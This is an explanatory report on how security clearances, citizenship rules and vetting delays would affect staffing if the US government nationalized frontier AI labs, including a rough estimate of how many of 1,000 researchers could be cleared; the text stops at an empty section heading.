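# Security clearances and foreign researchers in a nationalized US frontier AI project

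## What would a nationalized AI project be, and why would its staff need clearances?

A nationalized frontier AI project is a hypothetical program in which the US government takes control of the private laboratories that build the most capable AI models, or of their leading research teams, and runs the work as a national-security effort. As of December 2026, the government has not taken over any of these laboratories, which belong to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who favor a takeover on security grounds usually argue that these companies cannot keep their most valuable secrets from foreign intelligence services, above all China's. Those secrets include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a researcher can memorize the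 methods and take them elsewhere.

If the government classified the work, the researchers would need security clearances. A security clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold one, and many of the people who build frontier models are citizens of other countries. A takeover could therefore exclude some of the people who know the secrets best. The number excluded would depend first on the form of the takeover, since some forms would require clearances for nearly everyone and others for nobody.

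### The main proposals

The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. He mainly expected an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily. He thought the military might employ lab researchers directly, but he did not expect it. Once the labs had joined, he expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

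Aschenbrenner expected the team to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and to work inside a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a sealed room or building for handling secret material. His chapter on lab security in *Situational Awareness* adds clearances, regular integrity tests and strict limits on what teams could share with each other. He argued that only the government could vet employees this intensely and threaten them with prison for leaks. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, though probably only dozens at a given lab needed the working details of any one breakthrough. He proposed bringing Britain, Japan and South Korea into an alliance around the project, but he did not say which of the few hundred researchers would be eligible to work on it.

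Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made the idea the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, modeled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top grade in the system that lets the Pentagon move its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. The recommendation contains nothing about staff, clearances or citizenship. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea to the commission as one of its members, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts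 with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) devotes far more space to personnel. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI wrote it after a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. It covers superintelligence, AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. The Harrises declined to choose among nationalizing the labs, contracting with them, and steering them from a distance with money and infrastructure, but their practical advice points to a partnership. The Energy Department would supervise because of its expertise in supercomputers, secure infrastructure and nonproliferation. The labs would do the work because most of the specialists doubted that the government could run such a project day to day.

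Harris and Harris would require everyone on the project to be cleared. Vetting would cover where a person's relatives live and where the person has traveled. Monitoring would continue afterwards and could include inspecting private phones and laptops. They concede that such measures slow research and frustrate researchers, and that the project would need foreign talent. They suggest greatly expanding the Limited Access Authorization, a narrow permission for a non-citizen with rare skills to see certain classified information.

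Harris and Harris's most unusual suggestion is to use private background-check firms. National-security professionals told them that the ordinary Top Secret process is too slow and overlooks useful data, including much that is openly available. They would have the president issue an executive order that ties access to the results of the private checks and lets labs hire and dismiss people based on those results. They add that the "cleared contractors" at the project's data centers need not hold government clearances. However thorough, a private check does not by itself legally entitle anyone to see classified information, so either the president would have to rewrite the access rules, or the project would have to keep some of its secrets outside the classification system and rely on trade-secret law.

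### Degrees of government control

By 2026, people with different aims were talking about nationalization. Alex Karp, who runs the defense-software company Palantir, warned fellow executives that supporters of nationalizing the labs had momentum, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, complained that both companies had come to put investor value ahead of the public interest. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a much milder step, a 5% public stake in the leading AI companies, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

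Staff need clearances when their work is secret, not simply because the government owns their employer. The US Postal Service belongs to the government, but most of its workers never see classified information. A government could in principle own an AI lab outright and publish everything it did. A 5% public stake in AI companies would not require clearances either, since it would give the public a share of the companies' value but no ownership of their research.

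Under **full ownership** for security purposes, the government would buy or seize the labs, and their researchers would become federal employees or work for a federal corporation. All of the labs' knowledge would belong to the government, so officials could classify whatever met the legal standard. Anyone who handled the classified material would need a clearance.

In a **contractor-run classified program**, the companies stay private and continue to employ the researchers. The government pays for the work, and the contract specifies which parts of it are secret. Lockheed Martin builds military aircraft this way, and private contractors manage most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos. Every employee with access to the classified parts needs a clearance. The company also needs a facility clearance, for which officials examine its foreign owners and investors.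 Kuiken's description and Aschenbrenner's main forecast both fit this model.

The companies might not have much choice about signing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, described a single project under direct government control as the extreme end of a range, and named the Defense Production Act as one way to get there. The act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires, and lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and facilities. On a literal reading, the president could reserve so much computing power for the government's project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without Congress or the courts. The blogger jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that in February 2026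 the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) threatened to invoke the act to change Anthropic's terms of service. The dispute ended when the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

The loosest arrangement is **private labs under government security rules**. The company owns and funds its research, while officials set conditions such as background checks, limits on who can access the model weights, or a government review before release. Staff would not need clearances by default, because nothing in the lab is classified. The lab could screen all its staff, including foreigners, by any method it and the government agreed on.

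These arrangements can also coexist in one company, which might have one team on a classified contract and a thousand other people on ordinary products, so the number of clearances depends on where officials draw the line. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a study of model-weight security at the research organization RAND, argued for drawing it narrowly in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Nevo said that most work in the labs does not require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model, and that the strictest protections would cover only small groups. That reasoning is more convincing for weights than for algorithmic secrets. A lab can keep most of its staff from accessing the weights, but an idea that makes training cheaper is useful to everyone who trains models and can spread through conversation.

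### When private research becomes classified

Most classification in the United States is based on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order lets an official with classification authority classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must fall under one of the order's listed subjects, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters that relate to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

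Frontier AI research could easily meet the conditions on subject and damage, but privately funded research fails the first condition. When a lab discovers a better training method with its own money, the lab owns the method, and officials cannot classify it, however dangerous it would be in the wrong hands. They can ask the lab to keep the method secret, or they can use other laws. Patent law, for example, lets the government impose a secrecy order on a patent application. The order binds the inventor without classifying anything, and it does not cover methods that a lab never tries to patent.

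The main exception is nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, no matter who produces or funds it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". If an AI company's model worked out a weapon design, the company could hold Restricted Data without ever having signed a government contract. The method used to train the model would still be the company's own. Congress has not passed a similar statute for AI.

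A takeover would remove ownership as an obstacle to classification. Full ownership would remove it on the first day for everything the lab has. A contract would remove it only for the work it covers, and the government would have to acquire rights in the lab's earlier research before classifying it. Someone with authority would still have to decide to classify the material, but a single directive could cover the weights, the training code and the unpublished results.

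That directive would change the researchers' legal position. Someone who could read a set of experiment logs on Friday would need a clearance to open them on Monday. A researcher who described an unpublished method to a friend at another company could be charged under the espionage laws, whereas before the takeover they would have risked a lawsuit and perhaps a trade-secret prosecution. The directive would not erase what people already remembered, and published papers would stay public.

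### What a clearance allows

The ordinary clearance levels correspond to the harm a leak could do. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". A person with a clearance at one level is also eligible for everything below it. People can't apply on their own and must be sponsored by a government agency or an employer with a classified contract. Investigators then look into the person's life, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance based on the findings, a step known as adjudication.

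The Energy Department has its own names for clearances, which would matter if it supervised the project, as Harris and Harris suggest. Its Q clearance corresponds roughly to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret. The match is inexact because the department's system also covers Restricted Data, which an L holder can see only up to the Confidential level.

Agencies put their most sensitive material into compartments, and even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval and a formal briefing to enter each one. Information about intelligence sources and methods is called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and a Top Secret clearance with access to it is abbreviated TS/SCI. Aschenbrenner wrote that the project's computer networks should meet TS/SCI requirements. Military and other agencies also run special access programs, which work similarly.

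A clearance only makes a person eligible to see classified information. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and whoever holds the information must judge that the person needs it for the job, a requirement called "need to know." If an AI project applied this requirement strictly, some cleared researchers would be unable to read one another's results. That would be a considerable change for laboratories where, according to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people had access to the main secrets.

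### Citizens, permanent residents and foreign persons

The citizenship rule comes from Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995. Under the order, only US citizens are eligible for access to classified information, though some non-citizens with special expertise can get limited access. Because the rule is in an executive order, a later president could change it without a vote in Congress.

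Debates about foreign researchers often confuse several legal categories. An engineer who was born in India and comes to California on a work visa is at first a *foreign person* under export-control law, which means someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. If the employer shows this engineer controlled technology in California, the law treats that as an export to India, called a *deemed export*, and the employer may need a license for it.

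Some years later the engineer gets a green card and becomes a *permanent resident*. The deemed-export rule no longer applies, so the employer can share controlled technology with the engineer as freely as with an American colleague. But the engineer is still a *non-citizen* and cannot hold an ordinary clearance. A lab that follows every export rule may therefore employ many people whom a classified project would have to turn away.

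If the engineer later becomes a US citizen, that bar no longer applies either. Investigators will ask about relatives and property in India, but the engineer is now eligible to apply. The engineer is still *foreign-born*, a term that covers everyone born outside the United States, whatever their current citizenship. A count of foreign-born researchers includes people who can hold clearances, so it overstates how many the citizenship rule would exclude.

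### The NSA's cryptography proposal

The closest thing so far to a clearance requirement for private AI research concerns code-breaking. On December 6, 2026, Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping service, was considering new rules for AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the rules might require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings (republished by Geo News, 2026, as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*).

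*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Reuters' sources said all three did, Anthropic from October and Google in November, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Under this arrangement, the loosest of the three, the labs still manage their own security, but the government puts more pressure on them than anyone had announced.

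A clearance rule would go further, and its legal basis is unclear. Employers often require clearances for private staff who do sensitive government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information about cryptology, but the government does not own mathematics that a company discovers on its own. To require clearances, the NSA would probably need the companies' consent, a contract, or another legal authority.

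Altman has accepted that the government should decide, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". Cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do whatever research Americans could not. One of the anonymous sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

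The other source said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. The companies employ foreign experts around the world, and under the proposed rules they would have to seek exemptions for these experts or reserve key research for American staff.

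## How many researchers at US AI labs could be cleared?

The number depends mainly on how many of the researchers are US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), a legal analysis of how labs could screen foreign staff, notes that company-level figures are not public. The labs must have them, though, because US employers have to keep a form for every hire on which the person attests to being a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. And when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company stopped its foreign-person employees from using them, so it could evidently identify those employees.

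Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, mostly where researchers were born, where they earned their first degree, and which visas their employers obtained for them.

### What the substitutes measure

Counts by birthplace include naturalized citizens. *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), a count by the Institute for Progress think tank, found that 25 of 42 leading US AI startups had an immigrant founder. One of those founders, Elon Musk of OpenAI, was born in South Africa but has been a US citizen since 2002.

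Most studies of AI talent assign researchers to countries by where they earned their first degree, because researchers list that on their CVs and birthplaces are harder to find. This produces errors in both directions. An American who went to college in Toronto counts as Canadian. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives an example of the opposite error. Ricky Wang, who worked on the core technical team for OpenAI's video model Sora, grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but counts as American because he studied at Berkeley.

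Visa records reflect citizenship more directly, since everyone on a work visa is a non-citizen. But they miss green-card holders, who are also non-citizens and don't need work visas.

These measures can differ so much from the non-citizen share because becoming a citizen takes a long time. An immigrant normally has to hold a green card for five years before applying, or three if married to a citizen, and years on a student or work visa don't count. Someone who arrived for a PhD in 2015, finished in 2020 and got a green card in 2023 could not apply until about 2028. People born in India or China often wait longer for a green card because of annual limits per country. Neither country allows dual citizenship, so some people who qualify may choose not to apply. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, Washington Post, 2026) reports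 the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had a green card but was still a Saudi national.

### Where leading researchers come from

A frequently cited estimate is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET ranked US-affiliated researchers on their AI papers from 2010 to 2021 and took the top 100 on each of three measures: number of papers, citations, and h-index, a score that combines the two. This gave 217 people after duplicates were removed. CSET then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for signs that a person was born abroad, went to high school abroad, or took any degree abroad.

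An American with a master's degree from Cambridge would therefore count toward the 70%. CSET made no claim about anyone's immigration status, and its sample is not much like the staff of a frontier lab. About 74% of the 217 held university posts while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired. Older immigrants have had more time to become citizens, so a lab staffed mostly by people around 30 could have a smaller share of foreign-born staff than CSET's group and still have a larger share of non-citizens.

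MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers a younger and broader group. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, sampled researchers who had papers accepted at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, and grouped them by the country where they earned their first degree. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the United States, according to a New York Times report carried by WRAL TechWire, *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* MacroPolo's own summary gives the same combined share, 75%. In 2019, the shares were 27% for China and 31% for the United States.

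The 38% figure is reliable only for authors at US institutions in 2022. Just Security misapplied it to everyone who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, wherever they worked. That version probably comes from a website that uses MacroPolo's name and calls its data version 3.0 of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and its closing notice ruled out any new work on its site. The version 3.0 numbers also conflict with better-documented research. They put the share of China-educated researchers who work in China at 11%, while the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) found 69%.

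Carnegie repeated MacroPolo's study with more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and found that the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) used a smaller sample from the same conference, almost 4,000 people, and put the share at roughly 35%, about the same as the share with American first degrees. That would be a slight fall from MacroPolo's figure, but the samples differ, so a difference of a few points means little. MacroPolo's and The Economist's figures both imply that a little over 60% of top researchers at US institutions went to college abroad.

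The *AI Talent Report*, published by the president's Council of Economic Advisers in January 2025, counts citizenship directly, but among new graduates rather than lab researchers. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-relevant PhDs that US universities awarded in 2022, although the report's summary gives the share as "nearly half", which doesn't fit its own data. The non-citizen share was between 40% and 60% for master's degrees over the previous five years, and only 11% for bachelor's degrees in 2022. The "AI-relevant" category is broad and includes chemical engineering. The federal data behind the report identify students on temporary visas, so the report probably counts green-card holders as citizens.

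An older study, announced in CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work*, found that more than 80% of international AI PhDs stayed in the United States for at least five years. A team of mostly recent PhDs could therefore be at least half non-citizens, while a team of engineers hired straight from American colleges could have very few.

### Evidence from the labs themselves

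Conference data may not represent frontier labs well. The Economist pointed out that America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, while Chinese researchers have stronger incentives to publish. It also found that only 15% of 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, less than half the share among US-based NeurIPS authors. Some of the difference probably comes from the marketing, design and leadership staff on OpenAI's list, and the count leaves out Chinese-born staff who earned all their degrees elsewhere.

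A much larger share of Meta's most prominent hires came from abroad. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers joining it. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and that seven were born in China. The Economist, citing a leaked list of the lab's researchers, put the share from China at half. Meta recruited these star researchers individually, so they are weak evidence about the makeup of a team of 1,000. Some of them may also be US citizens now.

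Visa filings give at best a lower limit on the number of foreign researchers at a lab. Meta received about 6,300 approvals in 2025 for H-1B visas, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners, but that number covers the whole company. The government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). Some of them may have since left or obtained green cards, and other employees may hold different visas, such as the O-1 for people of "extraordinary ability."

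Anthropic considers foreign hiring important. In 2023 it told the Department of Homeland Security that a shortage of qualified Americans made AI experts hard to hire (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that immigration policy could hurt recruitment and that the government might single it out for "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". These warnings suggest that Anthropic has more than a handful of foreign researchers, but they don't show how many.

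OpenAI has shown similar concern. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national-security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them, Dwoskin and colleagues reported in the Post. Faster naturalization would let more people apply for clearances. In the remarks the Post reported, Mulligan did not say how many OpenAI employees would need the faster pathway.

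*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the best evidence that many foreign researchers have had time to become citizens. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who had published at NeurIPS in 2019 while working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, including 41 at companies and 40 as professors. Anyone in this group who got a green card by 2020 could have applied for citizenship by 2025, but Sheehan and Zhuang did not record how many had done so. Their sample also leaves out researchers who started after 2019, many of whom labs have hired.

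### Why the government might refuse a citizen

Citizens can still fail the vetting. Officials judge each case under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the director of national intelligence signed in 2016 and which took effect in June 2017. It has 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
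- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement and substance misuse
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Each guideline lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that can make up for them. A single problem rarely decides a case automatically, because officials are supposed to consider the whole person. But they must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, so an applicant can be denied a clearance without having done anything wrong.

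*Foreign influence* would probably cause the most trouble in an AI lab. Take a researcher who was born in Shanghai, became a US citizen in 2022, and calls her parents in China every week. Officials would want to know whether her parents work for the Chinese state or depend on it for a pension, and whether she owns property there. They would worry that Chinese intelligence could threaten her parents to put pressure on her. A spouse, children and a house in California would help her case by giving her strong reasons to side with the United States. If her parents lived in Toronto, they would cause little difficulty, but Defense Department appeal judges have held that applicants with close relatives in a hostile country carry a very heavy burden of persuasion.

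The guideline affects US-born researchers too. CSET found that leading American researchers, whatever their background, collaborated with researchers from China more than with those from any other country. Metz and Tan cite a count by the research company alphaXiv, which found that Microsoft shared credit with Chinese organizations on at least 92 important papers. Co-authorship alone would seldom lead to a denial. But applicants have to list foreigners with whom they have close and continuing contact, and in a lab where many colleagues are foreign, the list could include a researcher's friends, housemates or spouse.

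*Foreign preference* covers people who act as if they favor another country over the United States. Before 2017, having a foreign passport could disqualify an applicant unless they gave it up. Under SEAD 4, dual citizenship is not disqualifying by itself, and adjudicators consider whether the applicant has hidden it or acted against American interests. A French-American engineer who votes in French elections would probably pass. A researcher who had accepted money from a Chinese state recruitment program would face much closer scrutiny under this guideline and several others.

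*Drug use* may be the most common problem among US-born staff. California permits recreational marijuana, but federal law does not, and a statute bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. Past use is easier to excuse. In 2021 the director of national intelligence told agencies that earlier marijuana use was relevant but should not decide a case by itself. Applicants who stopped recently or plan to continue are less likely to be cleared. Lying about drug use on the application is worse, since it raises concerns about personal conduct and is a crime.

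*Finances* cause many refusals among ordinary applicants, usually because of unpaid debts or taxes, but few frontier researchers are short of money. Officials also look for unexplained wealth, but a researcher can document a salary or a sale of company shares. Investments abroad are more of a problem, and officials would also consider them under the foreign influence guideline.

### Official denial rates

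In the 2010s the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published yearly figures on clearance decisions. Some intelligence agencies refused clearance in about 1% of cases or fewer, while others refused it in roughly 5% to 10%, with the CIA and the National Security Agency toward the upper end. Refusal rates for military personnel and defense contractors have generally been lower, at a few percent or less.

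Applying these denial rates to an AI lab would be a mistake, because they cover only people who chose a job that needs a clearance, found an employer to sponsor them, and stayed in the process until officials decided their case. Someone who smokes marijuana every weekend, or whose father is a Chinese official, usually looks for other work. Employers ask about such problems early, because a failed application wastes their time. Some applicants withdraw when the process goes badly, and some sponsors drop a case before officials decide it.

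In a takeover, the government would be vetting people who joined a private company without expecting to need a clearance, including all those who would normally never have applied for one. It would almost certainly reject more of them than the official denial rate suggests, but how many more is a guess. Their lack of debt would help them compared with the usual applicants, but their foreign relatives would hurt them.

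### An estimate for a team of 1,000

These figures give rough limits on how many people in a research team of 1,000 could get clearances. The calculation assumes that every citizen applies, nobody resigns, and the government has as much time as it needs. It leaves out non-citizens who might get limited access, and treats everyone born in the United States as a citizen and everyone born abroad as an immigrant.

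| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born staff (assumed) | 700 | 500 |
| Naturalized citizens among them (assumed) | 140 (20%) | 250 (50%) |
| US-born staff | 300 | 500 |
| All US citizens | 440 | 750 |
| Refusals of US-born staff (assumed) | 45 (15%) | 15 (3%) |
| Refusals of naturalized staff (assumed) | 56 (40%) | 25 (10%) |
| **Staff who could get clearances** | **339** | **710** |

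The low estimate counts everyone in CSET's 70% as foreign-born, which is probably too high a share for a team that includes many engineers. The high estimate assumes 50% are foreign-born. This is somewhat below the share of US-based NeurIPS authors who went to college abroad, because labs also hire people whose only degree is an American bachelor's.

The naturalization rates are less certain because no survey of lab staff supports them. About half of all immigrants in the United States are citizens, and the high estimate applies that rate to AI researchers. The low estimate uses 20% because many lab researchers are young and spent their first years in the country on visas that don't count toward citizenship.

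The high estimate uses refusal rates close to the official ones, with a higher rate for naturalized staff because of their foreign relatives. The low estimate assumes the government would refuse 40% of naturalized staff, which is roughly the result if 60% of them came from China and it refused two-thirds of that group. The 60% comes from MacroPolo's data, in which about that share of foreign-educated researchers at US institutions had Chinese first degrees. The two-thirds is a guess, and so is the 15% refusal rate for US-born staff, which mostly allows for drug use.

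The Council of Economic Advisers' graduate data are a rough check on the two estimates. If half the team had US doctorates and half had only US bachelor's degrees, and each half matched the 2022 graduates in citizenship, 35% would have been non-citizens when they graduated. The two estimates assume 56% and 25%.

The citizenship requirement excludes far more people than refusals under the guidelines do. It rules out 560 people in the low estimate and 250 in the high one, while refusals remove 101 and 40. In the low estimate, reducing the foreign-born share to 50% would add 146 cleared people, raising the naturalization rate to 50% would add 126, and using the more lenient refusal rates would add 78. The labs could settle the first two points by counting the citizens on their hiring forms, but only vetting would show how many of those citizens the government would refuse.

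## How long would it take to clear a laboratory?

In mid-2026, contractors' employees waited an average of about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance. At that speed, a large AI lab would probably need about a year to clear its eligible staff, because it could not submit everyone on the same day. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that conducts about 95% of the federal government's background investigations, would do most of the work. DCSA also adjudicates cases for the military and its contractors, while most other agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases.

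### The stages of a Top Secret case

Take a researcher who grew up in India, worked in London for two years, and became a US citizen in 2022. Her lab signs a classified contract, and she now needs a Top Secret clearance to keep working on the lab's models.

The lab must first get its own facility clearance before it can sponsor a researcher. In its strategic plan, DCSA aimed to complete this step within 14 days for 90% of companies and within 30 days for the rest, counting from the day it received a complete application. If the review of the lab's foreign owners finds a problem, DCSA allows an average of 45 more days to fix it.

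Once the lab can sponsor her, she fills in a long personal history form. It asks for every place she has lived, worked or studied in the past ten years, and for people who can confirm much of this. It also asks about her relatives and their citizenship, her foreign friends, her trips abroad and her drug use. An applicant who has always lived in Ohio can finish the form in a few evenings, but the researcher has to reconstruct years of travel and find former neighbors in London. If she leaves something out, DCSA may return the form, which adds 12.5 days on average.

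Next, computers compare her fingerprints with FBI records and search credit reports, court records and intelligence databases. If the early results are clean, officials may grant an interim clearance while the investigation continues. The automated checks are quick for her years in California, but American databases contain much less about her life in India and London.

An investigator then interviews her in person and talks to friends, neighbors, colleagues and former employers. Her time in London could add weeks or months to this stage, since the investigator may need help from US officials in Britain or have to find people in the United States who knew her in London. Her trips to India are less of an obstacle, but the investigator will ask whom she met and may ask more questions later.

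When the investigation ends, an adjudicator reads the file and decides the case under the 13 guidelines. Her parents in India matter most, because one guideline covers foreign influence. If the file lacks details about them, the adjudicator has to write to her or send the case back for more investigation. If officials intend to refuse her, she can contest the decision, which can take many more months.

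The NSA and the CIA require a polygraph for their staff, as do some special access programs, though a Top Secret clearance alone does not. The examiner asks about espionage and secret contacts with foreign governments, and some agencies add questions about crime and drugs. Someone with many foreign contacts has more to explain and may need a second session. If an AI project adopted the NSA's rules, its staff would have to wait for examiners as well as investigators.

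### How long cases take now

The government has traditionally reported the average time for the fastest 90% of cases, a measure Congress established in 2004. In 2026 it began switching to the average for all cases, so reported times rose even where the work had not slowed down.

The Performance Accountability Council, an interagency body that oversees vetting, gives both measures for investigations in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers April to June. Times for contractors are from figures DCSA presented to an industry advisory committee, as reported in September by ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with clearances.

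| Official times in 2026 | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff, start to finish, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Government-wide, start to finish, fastest 90% (January to March) | 85 days | 148 days |
| Investigation only, all cases (April to June) | 57 days | 82 days |
| Investigation only, fastest 90% (April to June) | 49 days | 67 days |

The government-wide rows group Top Secret cases with some other high-risk positions. The council projected little change in the start-to-finish times for April to June, at 82 and 146 days, compared with its goals of 40 and 75 days.

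If the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, or seven months, before adjudication began. The published figures don't separate out applicants with foreign ties, so they don't show how much longer the Indian-born researcher should expect to wait. But a lab with many naturalized citizens would probably have more than a tenth of its staff among these slow cases.

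For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than investigation. An average Top Secret case spends 20 days in initiation, which includes the form, 97 in investigation and 126 in adjudication. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post by Ashley Jones on a job site for cleared workers, describes a different pattern in high-risk cases across the government that closed between July and September 2025. Investigation took 168 of the 220 days and adjudication only 40. The groups differ, but the comparison suggests that speeding up clearances for an AI lab working under contract would require more adjudicators, and that hiring more field investigators would not help much.

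### How the figures have moved since 2024

Across the government, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took 183 days in the summer of 2024. The time rose to 220 days a year later and fell to 148 by early 2026. Most of the improvement came from faster investigations, which went from 157 days to 67 over three quarters.

Contractors saw much less improvement. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (May 2025) gives quarterly averages of 239 to 249 days for their Top Secret cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) puts the figure for the fastest 90% at 227 days in the last three months of 2025. Secret cases rose from 140 days to 168, then fell to 156. The later figure of 243 days for Top Secret cases includes the slowest tenth, so it doesn't prove that contractors' waits have grown since late 2025.

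DCSA's backlog fell sharply and then began to grow again. Justin Overbaugh, then the agency's acting director, told a House committee in February 2026 that pending investigations had dropped from just over 290,000 in September 2024 to about 100,000 in January 2026, the lowest ever. His statement, *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*, gives the record high as 725,000 in April 2018. The council's report puts the backlog at 121,000 for April to June 2026, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter, and neither document explains the difference. The supplement attributes the increase to new requests from the military and other agencies, and to alerts about people who already have clearances. These alerts come from continuous computer monitoring, and investigators have to follow up on some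 of them.

These statistics may be inaccurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checked clearance data from seven agencies in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). It found that 86% of the timeliness figures it analyzed were wrong, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a faulty calculation method, which affected 95% of clearances across the government and made the process look faster than it was. Agencies told GAO that they corrected the method for data from October 2024 onward. Some of the apparent slowdown between 2024 and 2025 may therefore come from the corrected method, and the improvement since 2024 may be larger than it looks.

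Even recent figures are unstable. The Performance Accountability Council reported in spring 2026 that Top Secret investigations took 57 days, the fastest in over a decade. Its next report gave 90 days for the same quarter. Anyone planning a takeover would be wise to allow for an error of a month or more in these figures.

### What AI speeds up

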